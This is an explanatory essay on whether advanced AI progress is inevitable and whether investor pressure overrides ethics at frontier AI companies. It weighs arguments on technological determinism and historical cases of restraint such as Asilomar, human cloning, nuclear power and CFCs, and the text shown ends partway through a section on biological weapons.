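# Is AI progress inevitable, and do shareholder incentives override ethical concerns about it?

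## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) believe that nobody can stop its progress. They usually argue that the companies building AI answer to shareholders, who want profit, so the companies will pursue profit despite any ethical objection. They expect firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to keep building more capable systems until machines can do most human work, and to sell those systems even after calling them dangerous. They also believe that protesting or refusing to take part changes nothing. Some of them look forward to the result, while others dread it.

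The argument is mainly about frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Training such a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A company must pay for both before the model brings in any revenue, so it depends on outside investors or a wealthy parent company. Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, a report for the news site Axios. Mills adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list their shares at valuations that put them under pressure to keep improving their models.

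### Four claims in one

Someone who says "they'll build it anyway, they have shareholders" may be making as many as four claims. The *inevitability claim* is a forecast that somebody will develop advanced AI whatever choices people now make. The *override claim* is that companies that answer to shareholders choose profit when it conflicts with ethical concerns. People often add a more specific prediction, that firms will release systems they themselves have called dangerous. The fourth claim is a moral conclusion, either that objecting is pointless or that building is blameless, since someone else would have done it.

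A person can accept any of these and reject the next. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, says development will not stop, partly because militaries want "battle robots". That would hold even if every company put ethics before profit, so someone can believe AI progress is inevitable for this reason and still think well of the companies.

We also can't infer from the override claim what firms will release. A company that cares only about profit may still hold back a dangerous product if selling it would lead to lawsuits or prosecution. Mills reports that President Trump and others cite this liability when they predict a safe future for AI.

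Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the moral conclusion, though he shares much of the pessimism that leads to it. He left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. He does not believe the companies can scale AI safely, and he told Axios that the people scaling it "are doing something wrong".

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" covers forecasts of very different strength.

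| Inevitable... | The forecast | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| at some time | Somebody builds advanced AI sooner or later. | Humanity abstains for good. |
| at about this time | It arrives within years or a few decades, whatever governments and companies do. | A ban, a shortage or an agreement delays it by a generation. |
| in this form | It arrives as, say, autonomous agents that replace workers. | Societies settle on another design, such as tools that assist workers, and keep to it. |
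| by these companies | Today's frontier AI companies build it. | A state project or a new firm builds it instead. |

People switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make one of the boldest statements of the inevitability claim. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and they hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the course of civilisation. They focus mainly on the form that AI takes, arguing that agents that replace workers will outcompete tools that only help them. They accept that bans and other barriers can cause delay. They also give up any claim that particular companies are indispensable, because the only choice they leave open is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it.

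Barnett and colleagues treat only AI's eventual arrival as beyond dispute, which is the hardest version of the claim to test. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample but discount it because, they say, a single generation of restraint is too short to prove much. By that standard, no recent act of restraint could count against their claim. Most proposals to regulate or slow AI concern its timing and form, so the claim that AI will come eventually is not an argument against them.

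### Those who welcome it and those who deplore it

The founders of Mechanize also draw a moral conclusion, that people should speed up full automation. This conclusion depends less on inevitability than their title suggests. They argue that full automation is desirable, and list material abundance, longer lives and relief from chronic pain among its benefits. If they were wrong about the benefits, the fact that automation was coming would give no reason to bring it sooner. They also have a stake in the answer, since the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

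Hinton starts from similar premises but reaches a different conclusion. In a June 2025 podcast interview, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said of AI that "we're not going to stop it because it's too good for too many things", and named healthcare and education among its uses. He also said that the big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits", and that nobody should want this from the developers of such a technology. On the Big Technology podcast, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, he contrasted that supposed duty with the lack of any legal requirement not to wipe out human beings. Even if the law imposes no duty to maximize profits, much of the claim that shareholder incentives override ethical concerns still holds, because investors can press for profit without one. His complaint on Big Technology was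 about publicly listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed in September 2026, though both already had investors to satisfy.

Hinton has also described how the size of the investment limits a company's options. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (Ma, 2025) reports his view that the money will pay off only if AI replaces human labour. If he is right, a company that has raised the money is already committed to a product many people will object to, so ethical arguments made after the fundraising come late.

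Yet Hinton does not think that objecting is pointless. Others use the override claim as a reason to give up, but he uses it to argue for regulation. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he had little faith in individual companies to choose safety over profit, and that he wanted political leaders to step in because he thought only governments had the power to slow development. He thought companies should spend 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, and saw none that came close. A year later, in the podcast interview, he called for strong regulation that would make companies do good things for people in order to earn their profits. He can say both that "we're not going to stop it" and that governments can slow it because he is confident that AI will arrive eventually, but thinks politics can affect when and under what conditions.

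The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang accepts the override claim and uses it to argue against the inevitability claim. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, quoted at length in the weblog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that most fears of AI are really fears of how capitalism will use it. He suggested that people would worry far less about any new technology if the whole world were like Scandinavia, with universal health care, childcare for everyone and perhaps a basic income. In his view, companies lay people off to cut costs, not because the technology requires it. People who call technological unemployment inevitable therefore have not examined their assumption that the present economic system will last for ever. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he complained that people conflate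 technology with capitalism, and capitalism with progress, so that a critic of one seems to oppose all three.

Chiang's thought experiment works well for job losses but much less well for Hinton's greatest fear, a system that escapes human control, because a generous welfare state would not make such a system any safer. Chiang can set that fear aside because he finds it implausible. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes his case against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI programs design ever better versions of themselves.

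### Insiders and a philosopher who disagrees

Industry insiders made the override claim bluntly when Mills interviewed them for Axios in September 2026, saying that the race between laboratories, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The leading companies were then proposing more independent oversight, but critics told her that the trillions of dollars at stake would outweigh it. Mills adds two practical difficulties: some outside evaluators have close ties to the industry, and customers can always move to cheaper models that developers publish for anyone to run.

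This is testimony about incentives from a handful of people, few of whom the article names, and they do not all agree. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower" can find a way to scale the models safely. Kokotajlo, though pessimistic, thinks companies could force a slowdown by keeping their computing power away from model improvement. He also described employees who ask one another whether they should stop. He would have little reason to recommend a different course, or to keep giving talks to the staff, if he considered the outcome settled.

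Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, rejects the inevitability claim in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024). He calls it the latest case of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies must follow, and finds it "exaggerated and oversimplified". On business, he cites a July 2024 report that AI had had almost no economic impact, though that report is too old to be much evidence about 2026. On education, he doubts that chatbots are worth the loss of the student essay. He thinks the argument from competition has real force in national security, but warns that giving in to it favours an arms race over arms control. He also notes that the companies that call AI inevitable profit from its adoption.

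Eisikovits's best evidence is the smartphone. For about fifteen years Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life. Then data on harm to teenagers appeared, and school districts began to ban phones. The example shows that people can reverse the use of a technology after it has spread, but not that they can reverse its development, since manufacturers went on making phones. Eisikovits therefore has a good reply to anyone who says that schools, hospitals and offices must adopt AI in the form companies now sell. His reply to Hinton is weaker, because Hinton is talking about whether anyone will build AI.

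### How company leaders write about history

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares how the chief executives of two AI companies present the future in essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Through close reading, Barkett identifies in both essays a device the study calls "teleological naturalization". The writer presents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, as the next stage of human history, which obscures the decisions of particular firms and investors.

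Altman's essay fits the description well. He places the Intelligence Age after the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age. In his history of computing, "we" learned to melt sand and make chips from it, where "we" means all of humanity over thousands of years. He sums up decades of rival research programmes and enormous bets in three words, "deep learning worked". But he lists "human will" alongside computing power and energy among the things that lead to the Intelligence Age, which leaves some room for choice.

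The case against Amodei's essay is weaker. Barkett relies on a passage in which Amodei says that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI can get it there sooner. That is a hedged statement about political values, not a forecast that AI must arrive. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) supports Barkett's thesis better. It describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The business site Quartz read that essay as arguing that the prize is too great for anyone inside the race to be trusted to judge when to slow down. On that reading, the head of a frontier AI company comes close to asserting both the inevitability claim and the override claim.

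Barkett also observes that neither of the 2024 essays mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. This is the most useful finding for the override claim, because the leaders' public account of why AI is coming leaves out the motive that their critics put first. The omission could be ordinary salesmanship, since talk of destiny props up a company's valuation. Barkett accepts this as part of the explanation but thinks that the position of such firms pushes their leaders towards the same rhetoric whatever they intend. Two essays are too little evidence to decide between those explanations, and Barkett acknowledges that the study has no comparable firm to test against and no evidence of whether readers believed the essays.

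This kind of language is also common outside the companies. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one manifesto from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development unrestrained; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalised communities. They conclude that each camp treats AI's path as predetermined unless the world adopts that camp's remedy.

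Oldenburg and Papyshev give too little weight to the "unless." MIRI asks governments for a global off-switch, and DAIR defends the refusal to build as a legitimate choice. Neither position makes sense if AI will come whatever people choose, so both organisations are issuing warnings rather than claiming that AI is inevitable in the sense defined above. In an earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable. Governments have no shareholders, so the profit motive cannot be the only source of the idea.

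### The disagreement about history

The claim comes partly from a long-running argument about how technology changes. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into strong and weak "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and strong and weak sceptics. Strong transformationalists are certain of the outcome, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak sceptics dispute the rate of progress, and strong sceptics doubt that anyone can forecast technology so far ahead.

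In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. Ten years later he named three forces behind it: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion and the desire for competitive advantage, which would make people do anything to be first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the best-known model. He argues that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing rapidly and then levelling off, but that each successor climbs more steeply than the last, so technology as a whole grows exponentially. His critic Theodore Modis replies that the whole may be one large S-curve that we see from its middle. Well before its midpoint an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so we can't tell from past growth who is right. S-curves have not been a reliable guide either. Modis once expected internet use to level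 off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now near 92.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side must answer three questions that science cannot yet decide:

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could we recognise it?
- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Do innovations arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up?

Fisher and Severini turn the last of the three questions into a simple model. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each advance makes the next one easier and growth explodes. If the two are balanced, progress stays steady, and if bottlenecks outpace innovations, it stagnates. Sceptics can cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini conclude that a strong transformationalist needs favourable answers to all three questions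 and certainty about each, which they consider more faith than science.

That burden is lighter for the milder forecasts. If non-biological intelligence is possible at all, steady progress would also eventually reach advanced AI, so explosive growth matters mainly to people who predict roughly when it will arrive rather than only that it will.

Fisher and Severini also argue that, whichever camp is right, a company or state has a reason to hurry if it believes that AGI is coming and that the first to build it will gain a lasting advantage. When it hurries, its rivals have the same reason to hurry. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They infer that recognizing how uncertain the forecast is would give governments and companies room to act. But a single company that doubted the forecast would gain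 little room by itself, since its rivals would still be racing.

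## Does technology follow a path that nobody can change?

Barnett and colleagues defend the inevitability claim with an argument from the history of technology. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The argument has four premises:

- Every invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in a certain order.
- Different people often make the same invention independently at about the same time.
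- Societies that had no contact with one another developed the same basic technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
- If a technology offers a large and quick advantage, efforts to prevent it fail.

They conclude that AI able to replace human workers will arrive whatever people now decide.

The claim that AI progress is inevitable is a recent version of an old idea. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you feudal society and the steam-mill gives you industrial capitalism. The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the debate in the 1960s. His *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) separates two questions that Marx's remark combines: whether technology develops in a fixed sequence, and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society. The inevitability claim depends mainly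 on the first.

Eisikovits criticises the strong form of technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum plays the larger role. Barnett and colleagues come close to the strong form when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices.

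### Inventions depend on earlier inventions

Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Heilbroner gives two reasons why technologies develop in a sequence. A society can't apply knowledge it doesn't have, and it needs the skill and industry to turn knowledge into working machines. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. When James Watt and Matthew Boulton built useful steam engines in the eighteenth century, they struggled to make the piston fit the cylinder. An industry based on steam needed accurate iron casting, machine tools, specialised suppliers and a large stock of capital.

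The magazine Asterisk describes a "historical tech tree" that maps more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 connections between them. Its maker calls it a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link runs from an earlier technology to a later one. The tree is incomplete, and much of it comes from Wikipedia, but it supports the first premise well.

However, a graph like this determines only part of the order. Suppose inventions B and C both require A, but neither requires the other. Then either B or C could come first. Luke Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, uses this point against Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*, where he says nothing in principle forces tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Allan Dafoe, who studied technological determinism as an academic, discussed another example with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, when he was director of frontier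 safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He thinks people could have invented the seatbelt before the car and had it ready when cars spread.

Barnett and colleagues also say that invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But some inventions took far longer. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Asterisk reports is an Italian painting from 1338, when Europe already had mechanical clocks.

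Dafoe's account of AI explains why the wait between a technology becoming possible and someone inventing it may be shorter now. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before they could do much with them, because computing cost too much. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone was likely to make the breakthrough before long. On this account, modern AI could not have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later.

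That is good evidence for a time window, provided computing keeps getting cheaper. But cheap computing depends on people paying for chip factories and buying the chips. Barnett and colleagues infer their date of 2020 from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which reflects what customers bought. If governments or investors had made different decisions about chips, the window could have opened at another time.

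### Many inventors, one invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the same patent office. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

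Barnett and colleagues support these stories by citing the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Heilbroner cites the same work as evidence that research advances along a frontier of knowledge, though he admits that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic idea. Whether two inventions are simultaneous depends partly on what counts as the same invention. Asterisk gives three possible dates for the light-emitting diode: 1927, when a Soviet scientist made the first working version; 1962, when American companies reinvented it; and 1968, when the first practical displays appeared.

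Historians can count how many people invented the telephone, but a list of successes can't show that people soon invent whatever becomes possible, because it leaves out the possible inventions that nobody thought of.

The examples show that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Bell had taken up another trade, Gray would probably still have given the world a telephone. But they don't show that society as a whole had no choice. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial economies that had electric generators and a use for cheap aluminium. Those shared conditions could have been different, which would have affected both men.

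Suppose ten independent teams are trying to build a technology, and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that all ten fail in a given year is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. In general, with *n* independent teams that each have a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

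| Illustrative case | At least one success within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, 10% each | 65% | 99% |
| One team quits, nine teams at 10% | 61% | 99% |
| All ten teams drop to 5% | 40% | 92% |
| One team quits and the other nine drop to 5% | 37% | 90% |

If one team quits, the chance that any team builds the technology barely changes. Something that halves every team's chances, such as a law or a chip shortage, lowers that overall chance a great deal in the first year but only modestly over five years, because the teams keep trying. Preventing the technology altogether would require something that pushes every team's chances close to zero and keeps them there.

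The last row covers a case in which the teams are not independent. Suppose one team's published discoveries double its rivals' chances, and those discoveries stop when it quits. Its departure then matters about as much as a law that affects everyone. Something like this happened in AI. Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, although he thinks secrecy would have been more profitable. He also argues that very few people can advance the most capable models, and cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to a single researcher. If he is right, the founders of Mechanize underestimate how much one leading company, or a group of researchers, can affect the date.

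### Is there only one efficient design?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. They find the same pattern in biology. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as the octopus separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

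Drago replies with the example of the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use carts. Historians often explain this by their lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows. His objection isn't decisive, since a wheelbarrow is much less useful than an ox-cart. But if the usual explanation is right, a society can still know about an excellent invention and have little reason to use it. Drago adds that spiders have eight eyes and humans have two, so evolution does not always settle on one design.

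Convergence is also poor evidence about timing. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia more than 2,000 years before it appeared in Mesoamerica. With gaps that long, we can't use convergence to predict whether a technology will arrive this decade or next century.

Some of Heilbroner's own evidence weakens the case for a fixed path. He quotes S. C. Gilfillan, an earlier writer on invention, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control births. Heilbroner uses the list to show that inventions come in clusters, but it also shows that people can reach the same capability in many ways. It was therefore much safer to predict that humans would fly than to predict what their aircraft would look like.

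Scholars who study the *social construction of technology* examine how particular inventors, users and firms settled on a design. Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed that different groups of riders had wanted different machines. Some young men liked the speed and danger of the high-wheeler, other riders wanted something safer, and the modern bicycle came out of that contest.

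Economists offer a related objection called *path dependence*. When each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, an early lead can become permanent even if it began by accident. Paul David's standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists kept using because other typists had already learned it. Similarly, Dafoe notes that once a city has spread out to suit cars, it is hard to adapt for pedestrians.

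Dafoe nonetheless suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated, such as the claim that electric cars could have won early in the twentieth century if companies had invested more in them. He thinks costs and benefits usually favoured the path people took. On the other side, Drago cites renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was too expensive to compete. It now competes with fossil fuels on cost.

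The history of interchangeable parts partly supports both views. According to Heilbroner, the system appeared first in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country because governments showed little interest and the market offered little encouragement. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild tradition. Social conditions decided where and when manufacturers adopted this useful method, but did not prevent its adoption permanently.

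Barnett and colleagues support their forecast about AI design with a separate argument about labour. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous systems to have the same advantage in almost every job. This is a good reason to expect strong demand for them if they work well and cheaply enough, but it doesn't show that every society will permit them in every job. Drago expects a large rival market for tools that keep people employable, but he worries that it will shrink if many customers lose their incomes first.

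Dafoe describes a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to steer that choice. They must find two technical paths that would both work, then predict which will have better consequences. Finding even one workable next step is hard, and a person who could do it reliably would have an excellent business. So the design of AI may be open in principle but still difficult to choose deliberately.

### Competition in place of an inner logic

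Critics of determinism often ask how technology could force anyone to do anything. The historian Alex Roland, as summarised by Jedlička, says instead that technology opens a door. People make one choice when they invent something and another when they decide whether to use it. In *Is military technology deterministic?*, Roland (2020) goes further and concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

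Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door. He had developed this theory as an academic, in a 2015 paper on who, if anyone, controls technological change. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours can adopt the technology too, or refuse and gradually lose resources to that group. Every group makes a choice, but those that choose badly shrink or disappear, so over a long period the survivors look as if technology had determined their choices. The theory therefore doesn't depend on technology having an inner logic, and it is compatible with Roland's view that people could always have acted otherwise.

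Scholars disagree partly because they study technology at different scales. Those who study inventions closely see people arguing and making decisions, so they tend to favour social explanations, while those who study centuries see steady trends and tend towards determinism. Dafoe compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea rises when the Moon is overhead. Scientists who study how wind and thrown stones make waves would be wrong to dismiss that observation just because nobody can yet explain it. Dafoe proposes that competition explains the long-term trends in technology.

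Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who wanted to preserve a society led by samurai, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. By his account, the policy lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

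The case supports Dafoe's theory, since foreign power ended Japan's choice. But it also shows that a society can hold out for many generations when its rivals are far away. The sea protected Japan, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out. AI companies have no such protection, because a competitor can release a better model at any time. How far a company or country can depart from the common path depends on how strong the competitive pressure is and whether anyone can reduce it. Dafoe says that military competition has declined in modern times, though arguments about national security still influence governments.

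Heilbroner had reached a similar view through a different argument. He thought that technological determinism described a particular period, in which markets had freed technical change while the public bodies that might control it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until societies built far stronger public control. If he was right, technology seems to follow its own path because of institutions that people could change, although doing so may be very hard.

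Barnett and colleagues make a bolder claim about competition in their fourth premise, that nobody can hold back a technology with large and quick advantages. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, while nuclear weapons spread because nothing could replace them. Drago objects that the premise is unfalsifiable, because a defender can always say that any technology people held back offered too small or too slow an advantage. The objection succeeds if the defender judges the advantage only afterwards. But we can test the premise by asking what people at the time expected to gain from a technology, and whether they still gave it up.

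Drago also accuses the founders of Mechanize of acting as if they did not believe their own theory. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The founders can answer that the engineers they recruit will speed up automation, but they would again be conceding that human decisions affect when it arrives.

### How much inevitability the argument supports

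Even a strong historical pattern may not continue. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can discover laws that fix the future course of history. History depends on the growth of knowledge, and we can't scientifically predict what people will only discover later, because predicting it would mean already knowing it. He also distinguished laws from trends. A trend, such as the steady fall in the cost of computing, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

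Popper's argument weakens detailed forecasts more than general ones. In 1967 Heilbroner thought many scientists could predict the general nature of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, though not a timetable of discoveries. It is easier to forecast that engineers will extend a capability they already partly have than to forecast an unknown invention. Asterisk's writer mapped all those connections and still does not think anyone can use the tree to predict the next big technology.

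Nick Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture* is a more careful statement of what the history supports. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify when this will happen, which designs people will use, or who will build them.

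With that condition, Barnett and colleagues' argument supports the forecast well that somebody will eventually build advanced AI. Many groups want it, the prerequisites are accumulating, and any group that succeeds puts pressure on the others. A lasting and effective worldwide ban or the collapse of the research effort would make the forecast wrong, and the four premises don't rule out either.

The argument supports a particular arrival date much less strongly. Missing prerequisites can rule out an early arrival, but decisions about chips, money and law affect all the teams at once and could move the date by years or more. Demand for cheap labour favours AI in the form of autonomous agents, while the history of design suggests that a capability can arrive in several forms.

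Simultaneous discovery suggests that today's AI companies are not indispensable. If Gray could have replaced Bell as the inventor of the telephone, then another firm or a government could do the work of OpenAI or Anthropic, though perhaps a few years later.

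## Have profitable technologies ever been held back?

Governments, scientists and the public have held back several technologies that promised profit or military power, though seldom permanently. Barnett and colleagues say this happens only when the benefit is small, slow to arrive, or largely available some other way. Six cases let us check that claim against what people at the time stood to gain.

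### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. They saw the commercial promise almost at once. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a graduate student's 1969 proposal to use the technique to mass-produce human hormones, and a 1974 newspaper article about the prospect of bacteria making insulin for diabetics.

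Some biologists feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and others published a letter asking scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. No scientific discipline had voluntarily suspended experiments in a new field before, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

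The pause lasted seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead with safeguards matched to the risk, and that scientists put off only the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that the guidelines bound every institution that took NIH money, and that private companies followed them voluntarily. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT also agreed to halt some of the riskier work while a citizens' board studied it. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the city council then let them resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

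The NIH soon relaxed its rules. About 80 per cent of studies used one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1980 many of the scientists using it no longer had to tell the agency the details of their experiments (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and in 1981 the agency's advisory committee voted to exempt work with that strain. The episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

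Commercial work continued throughout. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter calling for the pause. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi writes that in early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team kept working with the clones after discovering the breach before eventually destroying them.

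### Cloning and editing human beings

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries responded by banning human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Nobody has produced a verified human clone in the thirty years since Dolly. Technical difficulty is probably not the only reason, because Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

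However, few people had much to gain from human cloning. Infertile couples had other ways to have children. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI partly through the history of other technologies, points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that no army has cloned its most effective soldiers. But an army that tried would have to wait almost two decades for its first recruit.

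Gene editing offered more, because it could in principle remove an inherited disease from a family permanently, and the CRISPR technique made it cheap. Scientists tried to repeat the method of the 1970s. *Trust in Science*, published in 2017, describes how in both episodes informal discussions led to a published letter calling for a ban on certain uses, followed by a larger conference. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials that involve edited embryos.

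He Jiankui's experiment shows that one laboratory could break the norm. His punishment seems to have discouraged imitators, since no other scientist has publicly claimed the birth of a gene-edited baby. But the restraint is less than a decade old, and by 2025 a few American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, when Vogtle Unit 3 opened in Georgia.

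AI Impacts says the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added requirements until new nuclear plants were no longer worth building, although the federal government never banned nuclear power. Public fear helped drive the regulation, especially after accidents. Rick Korzekwa estimates in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) that safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1970s and more expensive borrowing also discouraged construction.

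Limits on using nuclear power also slowed its development, which matters for the claim that AI progress is inevitable. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as is usual for a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High costs then discouraged further building, and countries that build reactors today still rely on designs from before 1970. Some demand has now returned. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart.

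### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already profitable when governments began to restrict them. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to worldwide cuts and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

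Substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept, but companies did not have good ones for every use when the campaign began. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and started again in 1986, when international controls looked likely. The threat of regulation therefore helped create the substitutes.

The ban on CFCs has lasted, with one known lapse. Scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one CFC had risen after 2012, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

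### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and 188 states have joined. Imperiale and Casadevall consider it a success because there has been no documented case since then of one state attacking another with a biological agent.

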